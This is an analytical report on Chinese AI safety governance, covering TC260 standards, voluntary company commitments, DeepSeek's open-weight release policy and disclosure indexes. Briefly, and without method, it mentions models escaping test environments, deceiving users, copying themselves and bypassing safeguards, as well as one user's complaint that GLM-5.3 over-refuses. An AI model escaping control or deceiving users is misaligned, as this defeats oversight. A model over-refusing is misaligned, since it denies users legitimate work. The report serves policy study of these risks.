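Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI guidance of the American standards institute NIST, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Some evidence supports this. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft map of 24 existing and planned standards to implement it. By that autumn, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

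Standards on frontier risk have moved more slowly. The 2025 map included plans for standards on loss of control, alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) and agents. One proposed guide would cover how to build guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI couldn't tell whether anyone was writing it. Risk grading was still on TC260's list of work for 2026. The labelling standards moved faster because regulators were preparing binding rules on the same subject and engineers already knew how to attach a label. Nobody in China or elsewhere has a comparably settled method for keeping a highly capable agent under control.

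In four commentaries on the first version, summarised by Concordia AI, experts also disagreed about which part of the framework mattered most. The China Electronics Standardization Institute stressed new standards, such as the one for generative AI services. A researcher at a government security testing centre drew attention to loss of control and emergency response. A commentary from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton. TC260 can more easily write standards for generative AI services than for unknown risks, because drafters need to know what they are asking companies to measure.

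### Zhou Bowen's working group

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety, WG9. A group for emerging technologies, which also covered subjects such as quantum computing, had previously handled most AI safety work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. The vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency centre, CAICT, a police research institute and the state's information security testing centre. The leadership therefore includes both people who study frontier models and people from institutions with close ties to the security authorities.

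At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways in which countries could recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more conventional:

- classifying and grading AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- companion services and other human-like AI
- agents
- safety guardrails
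- data security and personal information

The list doesn't name loss of control, although work on agents and guardrails could address it. The group is also supposed to propose an organised system of standards. In spring 2026 TC260 had not updated its draft map to match the second version of the framework, and it has since published a third version of the framework. AI Safety in China regards a new map as the main near-term sign of what the group will do. Its publisher, Concordia AI, is now a member of the group.

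The committee's 90-page report on agents, published in spring 2026, shows how research leads to standards. The researchers divided an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 security threats, with measures against each. According to AI Safety in China, they concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The researchers also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

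The researchers proposed eight standards and wanted six of them within one to two years. Their subjects include testing, secure connections between agents, groups of agents working together and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework is first on the list and will probably appear first. The third version of the national framework, published a few months after the report, treats planning and memory as separate sources of risk, much as the report does. The report probably influenced it, though the overlap may only reflect how engineers usually describe agents.

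### When something goes wrong

TC260's September 2025 emergency guide gives companies a procedure for handling incidents. Before an incident, a company should set up a response team, run drills and keep its test questions up to date. During normal operation, it should monitor its models' inputs and outputs. If something goes wrong, it should determine the type and severity of the incident, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if it is significant. Afterwards, it should review what happened and correct its procedures.

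The guide rates an incident's severity by the importance of the service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. A mass leak of sensitive personal data falls into the second of the four levels. AI Safety in China noted that the guide comes closest to covering frontier misuse in an example where a model provides techniques for hacking or stealing data.

These criteria work well for leaks but badly for near misses, such as a model breaking out of a test environment without doing damage. With no business loss or social harm to report, the developer might give the incident the lowest rank or not report it. Regulators would want to know about it before a more capable model did the same. TC260 described this kind of escape in its 2026 framework, so it has good reason to add a category for it.

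### The dispute over political content

The China Media Project objected to talk of a consensus on AI safety, partly in response to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China cared about "the same safety risks as us". The project pointed out that 10 of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 safety pledge had contributed to the standard for generative AI services. It argued that the standard is therefore a good guide to what those companies meant by "safety" when they signed.

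A set of sample test questions supports the argument. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the set, so it is decent evidence of how insiders read the broad categories on the risk list. However, it was sold as a supplement and isn't part of the standard, and examiners may use other questions. Under the sample questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism. When the project put a question from the set about Taiwan's democratisation to a Zhipu model, the model's output was that no such process existed.

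A study published in July 2026 by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group found that political requirements had become increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). The standards treat departures from the Party's account of events as a "content security" risk, so companies restrict or remove such material before anyone can read it.

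HRIC also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989 and suggested a change of subject, but it readily assessed Donald Trump. The test confirms the censorship but doesn't measure how much of it comes from the standard, because models can also pick up caution from their training data. HRIC cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, some from outside China, refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. China stands apart in requiring official approval to launch a public chatbot, and the standard behind that approval includes political tests.

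Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content is the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. But they point out that the same regulator, committee and companies are now also working on weapons misuse, open models and loss of human control. They think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese agencies and developers, because TC260 releases it during a domestic cybersecurity week and has used it to plan domestic standards. If they are right, critics can't dismiss the frontier sections as diplomacy.

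The 2026 framework strengthened their case. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) draws on interviews by The Guardian. In it, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese regulators had shifted their focus in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. But Wang thought neither Beijing nor Washington seemed prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

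The newer documents are still partly political. In the 2026 framework, TC260 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because they could cut China off from chips and software. A chip shortage is a problem for Chinese companies, but few foreign engineers would call it a safety risk.

The China Media Project better explains the tests a chatbot must pass today, while Sheehan and Singer better explain the direction of the standards being drafted. Some existing rules would be useful against frontier risk, especially officials' power to hold back a launch and companies' duty to report incidents. The question bank is less useful because it tests a model's answers and would miss most of an agent's actions. As long as there is a pass mark for political answers but none for refusing to help with a biological weapon, a company short of time will work on the political answers first.

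## Company commitments and conduct at model release

The official tests don't cover frontier risks, so each developer decides whether to test for them and how to respond to a bad result. Since 2024, many developers have made commitments about this, all voluntary. The commitments differ mainly in how clearly a company must state in advance what would stop a release.

| Document | What a developer should do | Who checks | Penalty |
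|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish risk thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them | The public, from what companies publish | None |
| AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Fund a safety team, test models, protect data, accept outside oversight | CAICT, which collects reports from signatories | None |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Compare each model with fixed warning lines and red lines | The developer that adopts it | None |
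| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Decide on open release partly by comparing the model with others | DeepSeek's own ethics committee | None announced |

### The Seoul and AIIA commitments

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, was the first Chinese developer to join an international safety pledge. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to test their most capable models for severe risks, set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework explaining both before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

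By spring 2025 Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories. Zhipu did not publish a framework by the deadline. It faced no penalty because the commitments include none and no government is responsible for enforcing them.

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed the Chinese pledge through the AIIA in December 2024. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, for instance by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They also promised to better protect data, software and hardware, to be more open to outside oversight, and to research the safety of advanced systems, particularly agents and robots. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

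CAICT gave the companies until 15 March 2025 to describe how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It pointed to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged the companies to share their own methods. Concordia AI took the follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious. That seems fair, but CAICT was collecting examples of good practice, and a company risked little by reporting that its safety team was very small.

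At WAIC that July, CnAISDA released an extended version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, which was also voluntary. In November, according to Concordia AI, CAICT found that most of the coding models it had tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Some of those models presumably came from signatories, but the finding doesn't show whether signatories did better or worse than other companies.

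### How far the likeness goes

Scott Singer compared the AIIA pledge with Western commitments in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. The China Media Project quotes him as finding a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on the need for safeguards against catastrophic AI risks. Both sets of written commitments call for companies to have a safety team, test their own models by attacking them before release, and tell outsiders something about the results.

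The Seoul and AIIA commitments are less alike in what they require after a bad test result. Concordia AI noted that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. A Seoul signatory should be able to name a result that would make it withhold a model, while an AIIA signatory can test thoroughly, find something alarming and still release the model without clearly breaking its commitments.

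The China Media Project objects to what the companies test for. The AIIA pledge includes red teaming, and companies already do something similar with the question bank they need for filing, which is partly political. A company could therefore truthfully report a large red-teaming programme that mostly tested for forbidden opinions.

The project also found that two scientists who contributed to the standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan. The project took this as further evidence for its reading of "safety", but it also supports Singer, since it shows that some people who work on China's political tests take catastrophic risks seriously enough to write about them with foreigners. Singer is probably right about what the pledge says, and the project is right that the pledge's wording isn't enough to tell which tests a company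 runs.

### Red lines from Shanghai

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, supplies the thresholds that the AIIA pledge lacks. A developer using the framework starts with a way a model could cause severe harm, then considers where the model will run, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

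The developer then compares the model with two lines: a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks a risk nobody should accept. Below the yellow line, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should strengthen the safeguards and limit access. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. In biology, for example, a model that explains a textbook method might stay below the yellow line, while one that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would cross the red line.

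These lines do not change, no matter what other companies release. But the framework is only guidance, and a developer that adopts it still judges its own results.

Concordia AI helped write a document that DeepSeek uses to judge its models. DeepSeek's own policy refers to the categories of red lines in the document, which is now at version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also paid Concordia to assess V4 Pro. It had no right to review or veto that assessment, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia's opinion of the policy would still not be neutral.

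### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", a term it uses for what others call frontier risk. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy is about dangers from powerful abilities with both good and bad uses. DeepSeek covers four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
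- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves

DeepSeek's list closely resembles the one in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "systemic risk" but adds radiological and nuclear weapons. The company may well have had European rules in mind.

DeepSeek approves a model separately for each way of releasing it. It can filter requests and answers on its website and API, but those filters don't come with the weights, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). A model can therefore be safe enough to offer as a service but too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek has to test every candidate for open release in all four areas with the filters off.

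The testers first ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters most for loss of control, because a model that can deceive its users but shows no inclination to do so is less worrying than one that deceives them regularly. A lack of inclination is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a malicious user can supply the intention.

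DeepSeek then assigns the model a level by comparing it with two reference sets: open-weight models and the most advanced models anywhere.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
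| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), at L2 DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that keep working after release, such as filtered training data. It must also consider a staged release, but doesn't have to carry one out.

Under the L3 rule, the strictest, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a safety margin between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

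DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, ChinaTechNews reports. This is useful because people working to a launch date shouldn't judge whether the model passes its tests. But everyone on the committee works for DeepSeek, which benefits from the launch. Chinese rules issued in April 2026 require AI companies to have ethics review committees, so DeepSeek may have needed one anyway.

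Outsiders will mostly have to rely on model cards, the documents that describe a model at release. DeepSeek promises to publish one for each general-purpose model, stating that it evaluated the model under the policy, listing the risk areas covered, summarizing the results and explaining the release decision. If it does so, readers will at least see whether the test results fit the decision.

Outside monitors won't be able to check the most important judgement, which is whether a model's safety margin is large enough. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert opinion, has set no fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models. 程 considers measuring that margin one of the policy's real tests, along with whether DeepSeek keeps running the evaluations without filters. Without a minimum margin, two honest committees could look at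 the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

### How DeepSeek would class a new model

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and its testers score the model's abilities from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented, and real testers would combine many tests with expert judgement. DeepSeek determines the level separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a dangerous strength in one area would still be visible if the overall score were middling.

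| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 74 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 64 | 61 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 58 | 72 | L1 |

DeepSeek could block requests for working attack code on its website and API, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. If tests show these measures reduce the cyber risk enough, DeepSeek can launch the service.

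The testers switch off the filters when they test the weights. The two L1 results cause little difficulty. The L2 result for manipulation requires a red-line analysis, stricter safeguards and a committee vote. The cyber result then determines whether DeepSeek can publish the weights, because it can't release them for three areas and withhold them for the fourth.

For example, the red line could be a model that lets an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network. If the new model still fails at several necessary steps, the committee might accept that as a safety margin and publish the model. If it fails only at the last step, the margin is thin. DeepSeek could then offer the model only as a service, or train a version that is worse at hacking and test it again.

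### When competitors' models improve

Six months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 85 for cyberattacks, and the best closed models reach 95. DeepSeek's new model still scores 82 but has fallen from L3 to L1 in that area. L1 requires no red-line analysis, although the model is as useful to an attacker as it was before.

A serious argument for allowing this is that an attacker who can already download the model that scores 85 gains little from one that scores 82, while researchers and small companies gain another free model. By this reasoning, a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what already exists.

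The argument works only if the other company was right to publish. If it was careless, DeepSeek can use that mistake to justify its own release, which a third company may then use to justify another. The least cautious developer of open models would set the L1 limit for everyone who used DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek relies heavily on precedent at L1, whereas *Beyond the Binary* argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety, "not ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure".

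A second model can also add danger even if it is slightly weaker, because it may be cheaper to run, easier to retrain, or have safeguards that are easier to remove. DeepSeek partly recognises this by requiring staff who estimate a risk to record the model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty. But the cumulative contribution doesn't change the model's level.

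The comparison is more useful at the top of the scale, where it prevents DeepSeek from being the first to publish a frontier-level hacking ability without checking how close the model is to a red line. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation put Moonshot's Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, about six months behind the American frontier. If DeepSeek's models stay about that far behind, most will reach no higher than L2 and won't need this check at L3, except where one is unusually strong in a single area.

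A simple improvement would be to require a red-line analysis at every level. The Shanghai framework already sets fixed red lines, so DeepSeek wouldn't have to invent its own. The analysis would take more testing time, but a company that has just tested a model without filters has already done much of the work.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting the model practise in controlled environments. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

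The caution was reasonable, because GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai built the model on the same base model as its predecessor and attributed the gains to further training. Developers can apparently make an existing model much better at hacking without building a new one.

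DeepSeek's rules would have been hard to apply here, because whoever chose the tests and reference models could have largely determined the level. GLM-5.3 was at L3 on CyberGym but L2 on ExploitBench. The level would also have depended on whether the reference models included Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model known for its hacking ability.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no such control once the weights were public.

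A delay can still give partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, and give the developer a last chance to find a fault in the safeguards. But two weeks is very little time to repair widely used software. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the evaluation ended, which suggests it expected the model to pass. The delay would have been more convincing if Z.ai had said which result would lead it to withhold the weights.

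The weights of Z.ai's model were on Hugging Face by the end of August. One user there, GrizzlyBear5678, complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that the model was so cautious that it sometimes got in the way of work. A single complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests that Z.ai trained some refusals into the model itself.

### Kimi's limits and ByteDance's safety department

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a promise of open weights, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), and then published them. In late October, Concordia AI reported new curbs on the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Anyone could already have downloaded K3 by then, so the curbs could affect only Moonshot's own service and its later models.

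The difference from GLM-5.3 is smaller than it looks, since both models' weights eventually became public. Z.ai's approach was still better, because a developer learns more from testing before release, when it can still change its plans. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot technicians, the company's research team favoured open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. A company may sometimes have both safety and commercial reasons to close a model, which makes it harder to tell why it did so.

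Concordia AI reported in mid-October 2026 that ByteDance has a new safety department. A ByteDance subsidiary signed the AIIA pledge, which commits signatories to having a dedicated safety team. The department is some evidence that the company is honoring the pledge, though nearly two years late if it had no such team before. Its value depends on whether it can delay a launch when product teams object. It will also have an advantage over its counterparts at DeepSeek and Z.ai, because it can still correct mistakes in the closed Doubao models after release.

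All three companies acted on cyber risk or on internal organisation. None of these steps required a company to withhold a model, and developers rarely publish test results that would show whether they should have withheld one.

### Is open release safe enough?

Recent cybersecurity cases support both sides of the argument about open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails had prevented leading American models from helping. GLM-5.2 was useful because it was open, so nobody outside Hugging Face controlled which requests it would carry out. The same article describes an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents.

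Z.ai argues that defenders need open tools because attackers already have them. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Finding flaws is a real benefit, but attackers can use a flaw at once, while defenders have to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. A small hospital or town council may take months to install a fix.

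DeepSeek makes a broader case for open weights in its policy. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour and allow users to keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs, so that they don't all depend on a few closed systems that could fail.

These arguments are strongest for cybersecurity and weakest for biology. A software company can fix its code in days, but making people immune to a new virus takes longer. DeepSeek sets separate levels for each area, so it could be stricter about biology. So far, though, it applies the same comparison with competitors in all four areas, so a competitor's careless biology release would weaken DeepSeek's own standard in the field where mistakes are hardest to undo.

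Concordia found that the August version of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model, was safer than the previous version, but that people could bypass its safeguards (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). Researchers warned that open weights make this easier for attackers with enough technical knowledge (Crónica Viva, 2026, *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa*). Better behaviour in the official app is therefore weak evidence of how the downloaded model behaves, so DeepSeek has good reason to test the model without filters.

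Tech Policy Press concludes that officials in Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is a fair inference from their decision not to stop the releases, but it doesn't show that anyone in government had measured the risk. Officials may have given more weight to the commercial and diplomatic benefits than to the risk, or they may have had no settled procedure for stopping a release.

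In its July talks with developers about foreign access, the commerce ministry considered limiting downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use the companies' services, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. DeepSeek now makes a similar distinction between weights and services. RANE's *China* (2026) reports that officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. This suggests that they were worried about losing valuable technology.

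Lawfare expects both Beijing and Washington to become unhappy with open models once these give everyone a powerful hacking tool, which could happen within months. For now, the October draft would give Chinese developers an automatic export licence for most open releases. DeepSeek's L3 rule is therefore stricter than the government's, but it is also easier to abandon. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek would face that conflict as soon as it had an L3 model that a competitor was about to match.

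## Counts and grades of what companies disclose

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often the nine main Chinese developers had published test results for their models, and reported in October 2026 that they hardly ever had. Outsiders cannot check a company's promise to test its models unless it publishes the results.

### 31 results for 857 models

The count covers 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis looked for results on harmful answers, attempts to get around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. It counted only results for a specific version of a model, not general statements about a company's commitment to safety, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news report on the study.

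| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 in the fourth row are what remains after subtracting the 31 and the 813 that China Economic Review reports. Of the 31 results, nine were published at launch and 16 afterwards. The other six probably had no clear publication date.

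The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. At the median delay, people can download and copy an open-weight model for six weeks before its test results are published.

Only four of the nine results available at launch dealt with behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to users. SecurityLab reports that just three documents tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological harm, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of this kind.

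### Choosing the denominator

SemiAnalysis counted a small variant the same as a flagship model. If a developer released a model in 12 sizes and published a safety report on only the largest, its disclosure rate would be one in 12, or about 8%. Counting by model family would make the rate 100%.

One reason to count every variant is that a smaller model may have weaker safeguards than the largest one and is cheaper for a criminal to run. But few people would expect a full biological risk assessment of a model small enough to fit on a phone, so it matters how much the result depends on the small models.

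The table below is based on the assumptions that only some of the 857 models were important enough to need published tests and that every published result belongs to one of those models. The second assumption is generous to the companies.

| Important models | Highest possible share with any result | Highest possible share with a result at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 857 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 10% | 3% |
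| 100 | 31% | 9% |
| 50 | 62% | 18% |

An estimate of fifty important models is surely too low, since it would mean fewer than six per company in almost six years. Even with that estimate, more than four in five would have launched without a published result. The 3.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Chinese companies report on their leading models, but with any sensible denominator, they rarely report before launch.

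Older models don't appear to be the main reason so few results are published. The count goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when models were weaker and developers had less reason to test them for severe risks. But SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and became common only recently. That share is only about two percentage points lower than for the whole sample.

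The figure is weak evidence about China in particular without a count of American developers by the same rule. They also release small variants and would probably score well below 100%.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known source for a direct comparison between countries is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute published the first index in 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. The latest covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It does not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun, which are all in the SemiAnalysis count.

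The institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators, from model cards, research papers, benchmark scores and news reports. They also send each company a 35-question survey. Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F. They include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert grades only the domains they know and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The standard is meant to be absolute, so a company gets no credit just for being better than its competitors. The institute running the assessment converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to zero for an F, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

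| Domain | What the experts look at | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies for managing severe risks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very capable AI | F | F | F | D+ |
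| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and policy positions | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall grade | | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Overall score | | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 |

Z.ai ranks above Alibaba by only a hundredth of a point, which is too little to mean anything. The gap between the Chinese companies and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is much too large to dismiss. But two Western companies did about as badly as the Chinese ones. xAI scored 0.65 and failed, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

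The Chinese companies have not been catching up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) reported "promising signs of improvement" among some of the companies behind the top three, which included all three Chinese firms. In the next edition, Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. These changes are small and don't prove that any company became less careful, since the institute also added indicators on military use and serious incidents between the two editions, and one new expert joined the panel.

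DeepSeek's grade is partly out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and its first recommendation to DeepSeek was to publish a full safety framework. DeepSeek released a summary of its risk policy six months later. The summary isn't a full framework, but it should raise DeepSeek's grade in that domain above an F if the experts grade the company again.

### Better models than paperwork

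Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, a C- each, compared with a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a D- for Meta. This domain depends least on what companies disclose, because outsiders can run safety benchmarks on a model without its developer's help. At least one expert found Alibaba's benchmark performance "stronger than expected". Both companies got an F in risk assessment, where the experts need to see a company's own tests.

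Alibaba's overall grade is nearly as low as xAI's, but the domain grades suggest that much of its problem is missing documents rather than how its models behave. Missing documents don't explain all the Chinese companies' low marks, since DeepSeek was also among the weakest on the benchmarks. The experts warned that passing these benchmarks shows only "basic functionality". A model can refuse a standard list of harmful requests and still be very useful to a skilled attacker, which is why the missing capability tests matter.

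### Line by line at Stanford

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures only how much a company reveals about a model. Its graders check one item at a time and explain what is missing. Some items, such as where the training data came from, have little to do with safety tests.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws fine distinctions in grading what DeepSeek disclosed about its training data. DeepSeek had disclosed that it crawled the web to collect the data for the last stage of V3's initial training. It said that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's output at that stage. The graders accepted that this clarified how DeepSeek got its data, but still marked a gap because DeepSeek did not separate what it had crawled itself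 from existing public collections, such as those of e-books.

Disclosure about training data is indirectly useful for safety. TC260's framework recommends keeping dangerous weapons knowledge out of training data, and outsiders can judge whether a developer did so only if they know what the data was. But a company could describe its data fully without testing for any severe risks, so a high transparency score would not show that a model is safe.

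### Do the graders mark China down?

Critics can argue that these measures reward companies for behaving like American ones, and some of the safety index's indicators support the complaint. Companies get credit for reporting to a G7 scheme on AI, although China isn't in the G7, and for signing the European Union's code of practice, which matters less to a firm that sells mainly in China. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, a form of accountability that fits poorly with a political system in which companies answer to the Party.

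Language is another possible source of bias. A foreign analyst who searches English model cards could miss a safety result in a Chinese technical report. The risk is greater for companies that sell mostly in China than for DeepSeek, which publishes policy documents in English. Stanford's graders cited DeepSeek's website and a supplement to a scientific journal article when grading the company.

The most serious objection to these counts and grades is that they leave out tests companies report only to the state, such as the self-assessments they submit for filing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that Chinese companies could also register their models for CAICT's assessments in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. A company that has satisfied both the regulator and CAICT may see little reason to write a model card for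 foreigners.

The Future of Life Institute gives its experts a guide to Chinese laws, standards and policy in each domain, to try to keep them from assuming that the lack of an American-style document means there is no safeguard. Its survey also lets companies supply information they haven't published.

The experts seem to have applied the guide generously. The institute writes that the grades of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. In its report, it also responds to the argument that obeying the government is enough, calling this "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI. The criticism is fair, since filing doesn't test for frontier risks.

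The complaint about Western forms is also weaker for safety frameworks than for whistleblowing. Z.ai promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the experts are judging it against its own commitment.

Some bias probably remains. Removing the G7 and European indicators would help the Chinese companies only a little, because these are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, and it would not change their F in risk assessment.

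### Unpublished or untested

The SemiAnalysis count is strong evidence that Chinese companies publish few safety results, but much weaker evidence that they do little safety testing. The firm acknowledged that companies could have run tests privately, and the institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The second claim is false for everyday and political content, because more than 1,200 services have been through the tests required for filing. SemiAnalysis could have found no public result for a model even if its developer had spent months on those tests.

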